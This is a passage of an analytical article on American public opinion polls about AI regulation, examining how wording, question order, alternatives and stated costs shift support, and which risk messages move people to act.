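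The bill led by 37 points on the earlier question, but by less on two further questions in the same poll. When AIPI and Ball gave fuller arguments and asked which side people agreed with more, 54% chose the supporters and 28% the opponents, a lead of 26 points. When they named prominent people and groups on each side, the split was 48% to 33%, a lead of 15 points.

The names seem to have affected Democrats more than Republicans. Among Democrats, 68% supported the bill at first, but 50% sided with its supporters once they saw who was on each side. Among Republicans, the figures were 53% and 47%. The critics listed included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House of Representatives, and the supporters included Elon Musk, so some Democrats may have followed Pelosi's lead. But the arguments changed along with the names, and agreeing with a side is not quite the same as supporting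 a bill, so the poll can't show how much the names mattered.

Answers about whether California should act also depended on the alternatives offered. Bold Decision asked whether AI policy was best addressed at the federal or state level, and 51% chose federal and 25% state. AIPI and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 47% said yes, while 34% wanted only the federal government to handle AI. In July, AIPI had offered a choice between California leading on regulation and avoiding "harsh regulations", and 57% chose leading and 16% chose avoiding them. These answers are compatible, since a voter could prefer a federal law, want California to act until there is one, and dislike harsh regulations.

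AIPI ran the joint poll through its usual online panels, so Ball's involvement couldn't correct for any bias in who took part. But the universities' poll, which different researchers ran in the same month with a larger sample of 1,685 likely voters, found 57% for the bill and 15% against. Most Californians who had an opinion on SB 1047 therefore probably favored it, unless they had heard only from its opponents.

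### What the SB 1047 polls can't separate

Chance can't explain the 37-point gap between AIPI's and Bold Decision's August polls, and opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in a few days. The wording and the earlier questions must account for most of it. But the polls also differed in who ran them, what answers they offered and whom they interviewed, since Bold Decision polled likely voters. The mentions of fines, bureaucrats and a threat to jobs, and the lack of an argument in favor, could each have contributed any share of the gap.

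The mention of bureaucrats probably explains some of the drop in support. Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI on liberals and conservatives in August 2026 and found that conservatives accepted specific interventions more readily than "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce rules competently. These were small-group discussions, so they can't measure the size of the effect.

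A pollster could measure the effects of wording and question order with a split-sample experiment. Half the respondents, chosen at random, would read "state bureaucrats" and the other half "state officials". A separate random draw would determine which half got the question about jobs first. Comparing the two halves of each split would show the separate effects of the word and the order, and comparing all four combinations would show whether they reinforce each other.

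### Three ways to ask about a pause

In April 2023, YouGov ran a simpler experiment in the same poll where it reordered its questions about extinction. It randomly assigned 1,000 Americans to one of three questions about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Mentions technology leaders' letter calling for a pause | 61% | 19% |
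| Mentions the letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tested. But with about 333 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is as follows for the four-point difference between 57% and 61%:

√( 0.57 × 0.43 / 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 333 ) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points

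Mentioning the letter raised support by an estimated four points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.5-point drop to an 11.5-point rise. If the true effect had been five points, an experiment of this size would have detected it only about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point effect, YouGov would have needed about 2,400 people per version. Weighting, which these calculations ignore, makes the estimates even less certain.

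The experiment rules out an effect as large as the one in the SB 1047 polls, but the comparison isn't fair because none of YouGov's versions was nearly as one-sided as the Chamber's. Even the critics' argument, that a pause would threaten research with "enormous social and economic benefits", appeared only alongside the letter's warning.

Support for a pause differed more between two polls that used the same wording than among the three wordings tested within one poll. A few days before the experiment, YouGov asked 20,810 adults the question that mentioned only the letter, and 69% supported a pause, compared with 61% in the experiment. Chance would rarely produce an eight-point gap with samples of these sizes. The letter had been in the news more recently at the time of the earlier poll, and the preceding questions were different. In the experiment, people had just answered questions about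 human extinction. If those questions increased support for a pause, as one might expect, something else more than offset the increase.

### Does it matter what pollsters call AI?

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, in which nearly everyone agreed that AI or robots require careful management, tested whether agreement depended on the term used in the question. On a scale from −2 (totally disagree) to 2 (totally agree), average agreement was 1.49 for "AI", 1.46 for "AI and robots" and 1.40 for "robots", according to the appendix from GovAI, the research center that published the survey. If the term made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large about 15% of the time (p = 0.146), so the experiment provides little evidence that the term mattered.

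With 2,000 respondents, this was a better test than YouGov's, but the statement was so easy to agree with that the choice of term could change the result only slightly. A more divisive question, such as whether the government should license AI or robots, might have shown a difference.

People associate the terms with different technologies. In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned each person the term "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" and asked which of ten technologies used it. The term affected the answers for nine of the ten, including driverless cars and Google Search.

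Even the term "AI" means different things to different people. In 2025, Ipsos found Americans nearly evenly split on whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found far more people concerned about AI than excited. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the newsletter secondraven, repeated one of these polls with 500 adults and used AI-assisted interviews to ask what they had been thinking of. It concluded that respondents were judging different kinds of AI.

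Describing AI as if it were human doesn't seem to change opinions much either. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles on chatbot technology or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while others read a version about "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers asked about subjects such as losing control of AI and the value of safety tests before and after the reading, and found that the humanlike language had little or no immediate effect on people's answers.

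A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks, and their views changed substantially. This suggests that the content of a text matters more than the choice between near-synonyms. But the study didn't measure support for regulation, and few polls ask people to read several pages before answering.

### Experiments on AI policy in 2025 and 2026

Naming a politician can make a policy less popular with the other party. In *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 people about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. A random half read that the idea came from Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator. Support was 69% without the name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, it fell from 59% to 48%.

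The overall five-point difference is borderline, because its margin of error is also about five points after weighting. The 11-point fall among Republicans is probably real, since the margin for that comparison would be roughly 10 points if about a third of the sample were Republicans. This makes it more plausible that Pelosi's name reduced support for SB 1047 somewhat among Democrats, since Verasight changed only the name.

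Information that makes AI look better can also reduce support for regulating it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. Those who read the positive message were less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI-enabled technology. The message wasn't about regulation, so a pollster could influence answers by asking about AI's benefits first.

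Randomized tests of question order are much rarer in AI polling than tests of wording. Some researchers shuffle their questions to spread any order effect evenly across topics. The survey behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at Stockholm University and the University of Gothenburg, randomly varied whether people first answered questions about AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Comparing people who got different orders would show how large the effect was.

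Unless respondents are randomly assigned to one question or the other, even a large difference between the results is hard to interpret. In June 2026, Verasight asked who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 49% chose the government and 15% the companies. In another survey, Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, and 43% chose the companies, 28% the government and 26% an independent body. People may think that companies should make their products safe and that the government should check that they do. But a lobbyist could cite either result as evidence of whom the public trusts.

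### Loaded questions since SB 1047

Supporters of regulation have continued to put arguments into their questions. In spring 2025, when Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 70% of voters thought Congress should not prohibit such laws "because it could roll back protections for kids and teens". To oppose the ban, respondents had to accept that reason even if they had a different one, and favoring the ban made them seem indifferent to children's safety.

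The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* reports a plainer question from that November, which asked whether Congress should use a military spending bill to "block states" from making AI rules. Of those surveyed, 57% were opposed and 19% were in favor. The question accurately described what Congress was considering. But some people may have objected to putting an unrelated measure in a military bill, and "block" sounds worse than "set a single national standard".

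Press releases can add their own slant to poll results. The Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reports that voters in one California congressional district oppose their representative's efforts to "weaken" protections against catastrophic AI risks and "water down" chatbot safety laws. A supporter might say the same proposals simplify the rules. Readers need to see the poll questions to know whether respondents were given a neutral description.

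### A checklist for reading AI polls

These questions will catch most of the problems in the SB 1047 polls:

1. Who paid for the poll, and did they publish the full questionnaire?
2. What did people read or answer just before the question?
3. Does the question include arguments or costs, and do they all favor one side?
4. Which answers could people choose, and could they say they were unsure?
5. How many people did the pollster interview, and does the headline rely on a small subgroup?
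6. Have other pollsters found something similar with different wording?

Verasight's June 2026 survey found that 89% of Americans agreed that AI companies should have to publicly disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. Verasight sells surveys and has no obvious stake in AI regulation. But the survey also asked about a public dispute over safety between the AI company Anthropic and the government. If those questions came first, they could have made safety tests seem more urgent.

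The wording is the main weakness. People had to agree or disagree with a requirement, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Verasight's summary also mentions no cost or opposing argument, such as the objection that publishing test results could help criminals find weaknesses in a company's systems. The question doesn't offer a competing policy either, and the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll shows that support for safety standards depends partly on the alternative.

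The sample is large enough to support the 89% figure, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, and agreement was similar in both parties, at 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans. The closest comparison among the SB 1047 polls is AIPI's July 2024 question on requiring companies to test whether large models could cause catastrophic harm, which 67% of Californians favored and 11% opposed, with 22% not sure. The questions, dates and populations differ, but a clear majority of Americans probably favor disclosure, and support would probably fall well below 89% if people heard a serious objection.

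## Does support hold when costs and alternatives are stated?

When poll questions include a cost or an alternative, more Americans still choose rules for AI than choose speed or no rules, but the lead ranges from about 10 to 70 points. It is smallest when the question includes a warning that strict rules might let China become the world leader in AI.

When a survey question doesn't mention a policy's costs or alternatives, approval is weak evidence of how much respondents want the policy. It shows that they would prefer to have the policy if nothing else changed. They might stop supporting it if it raised their electricity bills, or if they could have another policy they liked better. They can also approve of a pause on AI development, strict safety tests and faster medical research in the same survey, although a government would struggle to deliver all three.

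### Standards, a ban or no regulation

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies for advanced AI, presented in pairs. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to meet safety and security standards for their most advanced models. Under a ban, building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal until research proved them safe. Under "no regulation", companies would face no additional rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.

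Respondents preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was standards. Everyone seems to have answered all three questions, so at least 42% of voters (63 − 21) chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. AIPI interprets this as voters rejecting no regulation more than calling for prohibition, which seems right. But a campaigner who had asked only about a ban and no regulation could truthfully have said that voters preferred a ban by almost four to one.

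Other polls have found equally little support for no regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports 6% support in states with competitive Senate races and 8% in toss-up House districts. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports 7% in another poll. In that poll, 73% chose the alternative, even though it was stricter than the institute's standards and would have required a government board to approve models before release.

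When AIPI's study offered a choice between a ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans picked the ban, a gap of 17 points. Yet AIPI's report calls partisan differences negligible and gives the widest gap in the study as 11 points, on export controls.

### Why support ranged from 59% to 86%

AIPI presents eight of its questions as different framings of federal oversight and adds three statements that people could agree or disagree with. The table's last column leaves out people who were unsure.

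| Question | Arguments in the question | For | Against or for the alternative | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | None for the alternative | 78% | 8% | 91% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | Both sides | 69% | 19% | 78% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | Both sides | 68% | 20% | 77% |
| Required or voluntary review | None | 65% | 22% | 75% |
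| Government-led or company-led standards | Both sides | 62% | 24% | 72% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | Both sides | 71% | 13% | 85% |
| Formal review before release | Both sides | 65% | 19% | 77% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Both sides | 59% | 23% | 72% |
| A guaranteed "off switch" | None | 86% | 6% | 93% |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | Supporters only | 84% | 7% | 92% |
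| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | None | 82% | 8% | 91% |

The 19-point range among the first eight questions doesn't measure the effect of wording alone, because the policies differ too. A voter might want companies to test their models but not want government experts to do it. AIPI says it used split-sample experiments, but the published questionnaire marks questions that only some respondents answered, and none of the eight is marked.

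The three statements probably did best partly because of acquiescence, but their content also made them easy to accept. Respondents didn't have to consider what an off switch would cost, how it would work or who would control it. The statement about Congress included the claim that there is "a serious risk" of losing control and called only for Congress to ensure that someone addresses it, which could mean anything from a hearing to a ban.

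The high support may come more from what the questions propose than from a tendency to agree with any statement. Among people who took a side, 91% chose standards over no regulation when given those two options, about the same share as agreed with the three statements. An unattractive alternative seems to raise support about as much as having no alternative. AIPI could separate the two explanations by asking half its sample whether they agree or disagree that an off switch is unnecessary.

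Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 71% when questions included arguments from both sides. These figures are a better guide to public support than 78% or 86%, but they average over groups that differ a good deal. Only 50% of voters under 35 preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters.

### How fairly did AIPI describe the losing options?

In the AI Policy Institute's full questionnaire, *AI Toplines* (2026), none of the three choices among standards, a ban and no regulation mentions slower innovation, higher costs or competition with China. The institute's report says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", which is wrong for these three.

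The description of no regulation was the least fair. It gave no reason to want that option, while standards were presented as a way to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. The no-regulation option also placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which is more extreme than current law, since people can already sue AI companies for harm. Someone content with existing law would have had no suitable option.

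When other AIPI questions gave the lighter approach a milder description, such as voluntary review, light-touch oversight or company-led standards, it got between 19% and 24%. A fairer description might have more than doubled the 8%, but the standards option would still have won easily. Even these milder descriptions were not entirely neutral. For example, AIPI described light-touch oversight as the government acting "mainly after problems occur", which sounds negligent.

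AIPI described the ban more fairly, stating that it was temporary and what it was for. It mentioned no costs for either the ban or standards, which probably helped the ban, since stopping development would cost more than regulating it. But the order of the questions may have helped standards. Respondents had read about all three policies before choosing between standards and a ban, so standards looked like the moderate option, and people often prefer a middle option when they know the extremes.

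The question order probably also made respondents less comfortable with leaving AI unregulated. In the published order, they answered 15 other questions about AI before choosing between standards and no regulation, and the first of these described government tests for cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. AIPI could have measured the effect by asking half the sample its central questions first.

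### A local ban with a better alternative

AIPI tested support for banning data centers in a similar way. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to ban new data centers from their community and 21% would allow them. Support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the data center, when its AI systems had to follow safety rules.

The ban had the same wording both times, so the 19-point fall must come from the alternative or from the order of the questions. Just before the second choice, respondents chose between regulated and unregulated data centers, and 73% chose regulated ones. Some may have chosen that option again to be consistent.

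The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) claims "majority support" for the regulated data center, but the 47% who chose it are a plurality. Their nine-point lead over those who preferred a ban has a margin of error of about eight points. The press release also says majorities in both parties would accept a data center with guardrails. Those majorities come from the question about regulated and unregulated data centers, which did not let people reject both. When a ban was an option, Democrats split 44% to 44% between the regulated data center and a ban, and independents split 42% to 41%. Only Republicans clearly preferred the regulated data center, by 54% to 29%.

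The safeguards covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and jobs, but not electricity bills, which Navigator Research had found in December 2025 to be the greatest concern about local data centers. Navigator tested two replies to an argument for building more data centers. A call to build while protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their fair share beat the argument by 44 points, while a call to slow or stop construction beat it by four. Both polls suggest that many people who would support a ban would settle for conditions, though people living near a site may be less flexible.

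Opposition to data centers also depends on how the question describes them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that 61% opposed a local data center that summer. Napolitan News Service (2026) found only 40% opposed in May, after telling people that data centers support remote work, telehealth and streaming.

### Slower development, or a lead for China

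The drawback of AI regulation that pollsters mention most often is slower development. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans and independents.

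Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on keeping the United States ahead in technology. It had no obvious reason to want the survey to show high support for safety rules.

But nearly two-thirds of Americans in 2026 thought AI was developing too fast, so to them a delay would be a benefit. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) also reports that optimism about AI's effect on the economy, productivity and jobs has declined since 2025, so slower development may seem an even smaller sacrifice now. The question also used the word "maintaining", which suggests keeping rules that already work, and it combined AI safety with data security. Gallup named no specific rules, so the 80% doesn't show support for any particular law.

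Losing ground to China is a more serious drawback for most people. In the same 2025 survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, a firm that works mainly for progressive candidates and groups. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans supported this position than opposed it, but their support was weaker than that of Democrats and independents.

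In March 2025, Change Research had also found majority support for stricter rules, even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Most of those respondents still wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow China's progress.

The lead for rules or caution was about 60 points or more in three of the polls below, but only 10 in the fourth.

| Poll | Date | What people weighed against rules or caution | Rules or caution | The alternative | Share for rules or caution among those who took a side |
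|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | 2025 | Developing AI as quickly as possible | 80% | 9% | 90% |
| Balara (Fox News) | May 2026 | Promoting innovation | 80% | 19% | 81% |
| Fox News | December 2025 | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% | About 80% |
| Napolitan News Service | March 2026 | China possibly becoming the world leader in AI | 43% | 33% | 57% |

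Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI "with limited government regulation" or imposing strict regulation that might allow countries like China to become the world leader. Limited regulation was chosen as the bigger risk by a 10-point margin, and 23% were not sure. That margin is larger than chance would usually produce in a random sample of that size, but much smaller than Gallup's.

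The mention of China alone can't explain the difference, because the Fox News poll also mentioned China and found about 80% in favor of caution. Fox described caution as a way to manage potential risks to the country, while Napolitan called regulation "strict" and mentioned no benefit from it. Napolitan also made the alternative sound moderate by describing it as "limited" regulation, so someone who wanted a few rules could easily have thought strict ones were the bigger danger.

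In an older poll, the America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, measured the effect of the China argument more directly by asking people about the speed of AI development before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. The poll had no comparison group, so some people may have changed their answers because they could tell what the pollster was testing. But the 33% matches Napolitan's figure, so about a third of Americans may be open to putting speed first when China is the main consideration.

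A warning about losing the AI lead to China may have little force for people who think the lead has already gone. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 36% of Americans thought China was further advanced than the United States in developing AI. They might accept strict rules because they see no lead to lose, or reject them because they think the country has to catch up. Pollsters could find out by asking in one survey which country is ahead and whether people support strict rules.

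International agreements get less support than domestic rules. AIPI asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards and included the objection that China would keep developing AI without restrictions. Support was 55%, lower than for any of the eight oversight measures, and 26% were opposed. When the Fox News poll in May asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries on AI regulation and acting independently, they split 51% to 49%. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and about six in ten Republicans chose independence.

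### Would people give up superhuman AI?

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025. The institute campaigns against a race to build such systems. In the survey, 64% wanted companies either never to build superhuman AI or to wait for proof that people can control it safely, while 5% wanted it built as quickly as possible.

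The survey asked people about the benefits they might give up by not developing superhuman AI, as well as the risks of developing it. It defined superhuman AI as systems that far exceed the best human performance at nearly all mental tasks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 67% called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, 58% said the same of ending disease, aging and death, and 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to. Since 67% and 66% add up to well over 100%, many people must have accepted arguments on both sides.

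Just over half of the 64%, or about 34% of adults, would allow superhuman AI to be developed once it is proven safe. The rest, 30% of adults, said it should never be developed. An AI company could agree that superhuman AI must be proven safe first and still dispute what counts as proof.

The survey also asked people to rate several approaches to developing advanced AI separately. Slow, heavily regulated development got 73% support and 12% opposition, and an immediate pause until AI is proven safe got 64% support, so at least 37% supported both (73 + 64 − 100). They might want a pause followed by slow development, but separate ratings don't show which policy they would choose if they could have only one.

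AIPI's poll included a ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe, which is close to the institute's pause. The pause got 64% support when people rated it alone. The ban got 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when people could choose standards instead. The wording and samples differ, and "ban" sounds harsher than "pause". Even so, about two-thirds of the apparent support for stopping development disappears when people can choose a less drastic way to make AI safer.

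### What happens when people hear both sides?

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation takes people through a short version of a legislative debate before asking whether they support a proposal. In the summer of 2025, it surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in online panels. Respondents read a briefing on AI's benefits and dangers and a description of each proposal. For most proposals, they then rated arguments for and against before saying whether they were in favor. The survey took about 20 minutes.

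The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* gives the full text and results for six proposals:

| Proposal | In favor | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release for AI that makes important decisions about people | 79% | 20% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 78% | 23% |
| Disclosure to the government of how companies trained their AI | 74% | 26% |
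| Labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) | 80% | 20% |
| A ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 20% |
| A treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 74% | 26% |

Majorities of 53% to 69% found each opposing argument at least somewhat convincing. The most convincing argument against testing before release was that federal bureaucrats could build their own political bias into the tests, which 73% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats found convincing. Sixty percent found it convincing that testing would slow innovation and that companies would pass the costs on to consumers.

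Majorities also found every supporting argument convincing, so the share who found an argument *very* convincing is a more useful measure. For testing before release, that share was 33% to 47% for the supporting arguments and 19% to 25% for the opposing ones. Some of that difference may come from how the program wrote the arguments. Supporters could cite people wrongly accused of fraud or denied medical treatment, while opponents mostly made general points about markets and bureaucracy. However, opponents had the final argument in that debate.

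The final questions had no "don't know" option, which makes support look higher than in polls that offer one. On a separate scale from 0 to 10, 70% rated testing before release above 5 (labeled "just tolerable"). Independents were less enthusiastic than supporters of either party, with 63% in favor and 52% rating it above 5.

No comparison group answered the final questions without the briefing and arguments, so the survey can't show whether the debate raised or lowered support. It does show that large majorities can still support proposals after seeing arguments on both sides. In the SB 1047 polls, by contrast, support was only 28% after people read the opponents' case alone. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* reports similar results to the survey's: in nearly all the competitive states and districts it covered, every AI proposal got two-thirds support in both parties.

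### Choosing between whole packages

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two packages of features, much as a shopper might choose between two phones that differ in price, size and battery life. The researchers assign the features at random, so they can work out how much each one affects people's choices.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment of this kind from December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Before each set of choices, respondents read a balanced summary of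 AI's benefits and risks in that area.

Aiming for safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, from about 44% to 56%. That was roughly four times the effect of changing who would regulate or at what level. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. Americans also preferred government regulation to regulation by firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

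The 12 points are not directly comparable to the lead in an ordinary poll, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. In those pairs, the aim could not affect the choice, and a safety proposal won half the time on average. If *p* is the share of wins for safety when it faced innovation directly, then:

0.56 = 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p*, so *p* = (0.56 − 0.215) / 0.57 ≈ 0.61

Across the seven countries, respondents therefore chose a proposal aimed at safety over one aimed at innovation roughly six times out of ten. The American figure should be somewhat higher, but probably well below the 80% in Gallup's and Fox's polls, partly because respondents had other features to consider and partly because many may not have compared the proposals closely. Respondents chose the first proposal listed 56% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as aiming for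 safety. Random assignment keeps the order from biasing the results, but inattention can still make preferences look weaker than they are. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

Even proposals with the less popular features scored above the midpoint when people rated each one separately. A government that chose innovation as its aim would lose some support but wouldn't necessarily provoke opposition. The experiment varied only the stated aim of each proposal. Respondents did not learn how much safety they would gain, how much innovation they would lose or how either would affect them.

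### Costs that these polls leave out

Most of the drawbacks mentioned in these polls fall on someone other than the respondent. Companies face red tape, the country might lose its lead, or AI develops more slowly. Respondents did not have to decide whether they would pay $10 more a month for an AI service, accept higher supermarket prices or lose a free chatbot. The Program for Public Consultation mentioned costs for consumers, but only as part of a longer argument and without giving an amount.

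A pollster could test this by randomly assigning people to be told that a safety law would cost them $2, $10 or $30 a month, then comparing support across the groups. Because the money would be hypothetical, some people would overstate what they were willing to pay, but the differences between groups would still indicate how much cost affects support. Economists use similar questions to estimate how much people value clean air.

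Survey questions also need to describe the harm of delay in more personal terms. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts. Many of them might object to a safety review if told it could delay a relative's treatment by two years. Others might want the review even more, expecting it to make the treatment safer.

These polls also don't show how well support would hold up against a sustained opposing campaign. Their respondents read an objection once and answered within minutes, often after reading a reply to it. Voters in a real campaign might see the same advertisement about lost jobs dozens of times, hear its argument from politicians they trust and never see the other side's answer. Researchers could better approximate these conditions by showing a random group messages against regulation over several weeks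 and interviewing everyone again a month later. They would also need a group that saw messages from both sides, because supporters of regulation would be campaigning too.

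## Which arguments about AI risk move people to act?

Warnings about jobs, children and the environment have done best in tests of which AI messages would make people act, and warnings about extinction have done worst. It is much less certain that any of these messages gets many people to act, because most of the tests recorded only what people said.

### Concern, support for rules and action

A message about AI can make people more concerned, increase their support for regulation, or get them to act, for example by signing a petition. It can have one of these effects without the others, so a campaign that raises concern or support may not lead people to act.

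In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report an experiment from October and November 2024 with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned people to read one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictional politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs. The balanced one combined the two. People then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

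The table shows how many percentage points each group differed by from the people who read no statement.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant difference |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want intervention but no more willing to sign a petition. Only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign, although the paper's subtitle says that politicizing AI reduces the potential for mobilization. With the balanced statement, nearly all of the drop came from fewer people being willing to sign the pro-AI petition.

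Stated willingness to act was also a poor guide to behavior. About 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so a few minutes later.

The petition would probably have collected more signatures if it had been easier to sign. The link came on the last screen of the survey and led to another website, because the polling company would not let the researchers put it next to the question. Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% of the American population would amount to 6.8 million signatures, but that assumes every American sees the petition at the end of a paid survey, which no campaign could arrange. The researchers also couldn't match the signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment shows how the statements affected willingness to sign, but not how they affected actual signing.

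Warnings have raised support for rules in other experiments too. In May 2024, researchers gave some American adults a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education. They gave others a parallel article on AI's risks in the same areas, and a third group nothing to read. The article on risks raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect. The article on benefits did not lower it. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but couldn't remove equally hasty people from the group with nothing to read, so the groups may have differed in more than what they read.

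Brodeur and colleagues found that negative messages about AI's environmental effects also increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidizing the adoption of AI-enabled technology. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

Together, these experiments suggest that a short warning about AI's everyday effects can modestly raise support for regulation. None of them compared such a warning with one about extinction, and only Battiston and colleagues' experiment looked at petitions.

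### Which messages do Americans find most compelling?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings would make Americans most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

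The online survey ran on October 20 and 21, 2025, with 1,063 respondents. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. On average, a respondent saw each of the 18 messages a little more than three times (15 × 4 / 18).

The advantage of this method, maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), is that people have to choose between messages. If they rated each message instead, they could call all 18 very compelling. A score of about zero means people picked a message as the best about as often as they picked it as the worst.

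Messages about jobs ranked as the most compelling, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction, which had a modest score. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk ranked last.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result for jobs partly to inflation and the cost of living, which make the threat of losing work feel immediate. They think messages about children did well because both parties care about children's safety and the subject is emotional. People in their focus groups repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides led to news coverage of the dangers of chatbots. The three messages about children also got similar scores, so the theme's success did not depend on one well-written message.

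The mental health theme had only three messages, and one of them lowered its average considerably. That message described AI as a good therapist until "it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero. Better messages about extinction might also have scored higher. But extinction ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, so wording alone is less likely to explain its position. The exception was people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six. The paper's abstract is therefore slightly wrong to call it the worst theme "across all demographics".

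MaxDiff scores are also purely relative, so they don't show how many people any theme would persuade. The survey had no comparison group that saw no messages, and respondents had no chance to sign anything. They judged which of four sentences was the most compelling, and people aren't always good at predicting what will make them act.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give a reason to doubt that arguments about jobs move people to act. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That could explain why the pessimistic statement about jobs that Battiston and colleagues tested raised support for intervention but not willingness to sign a petition.

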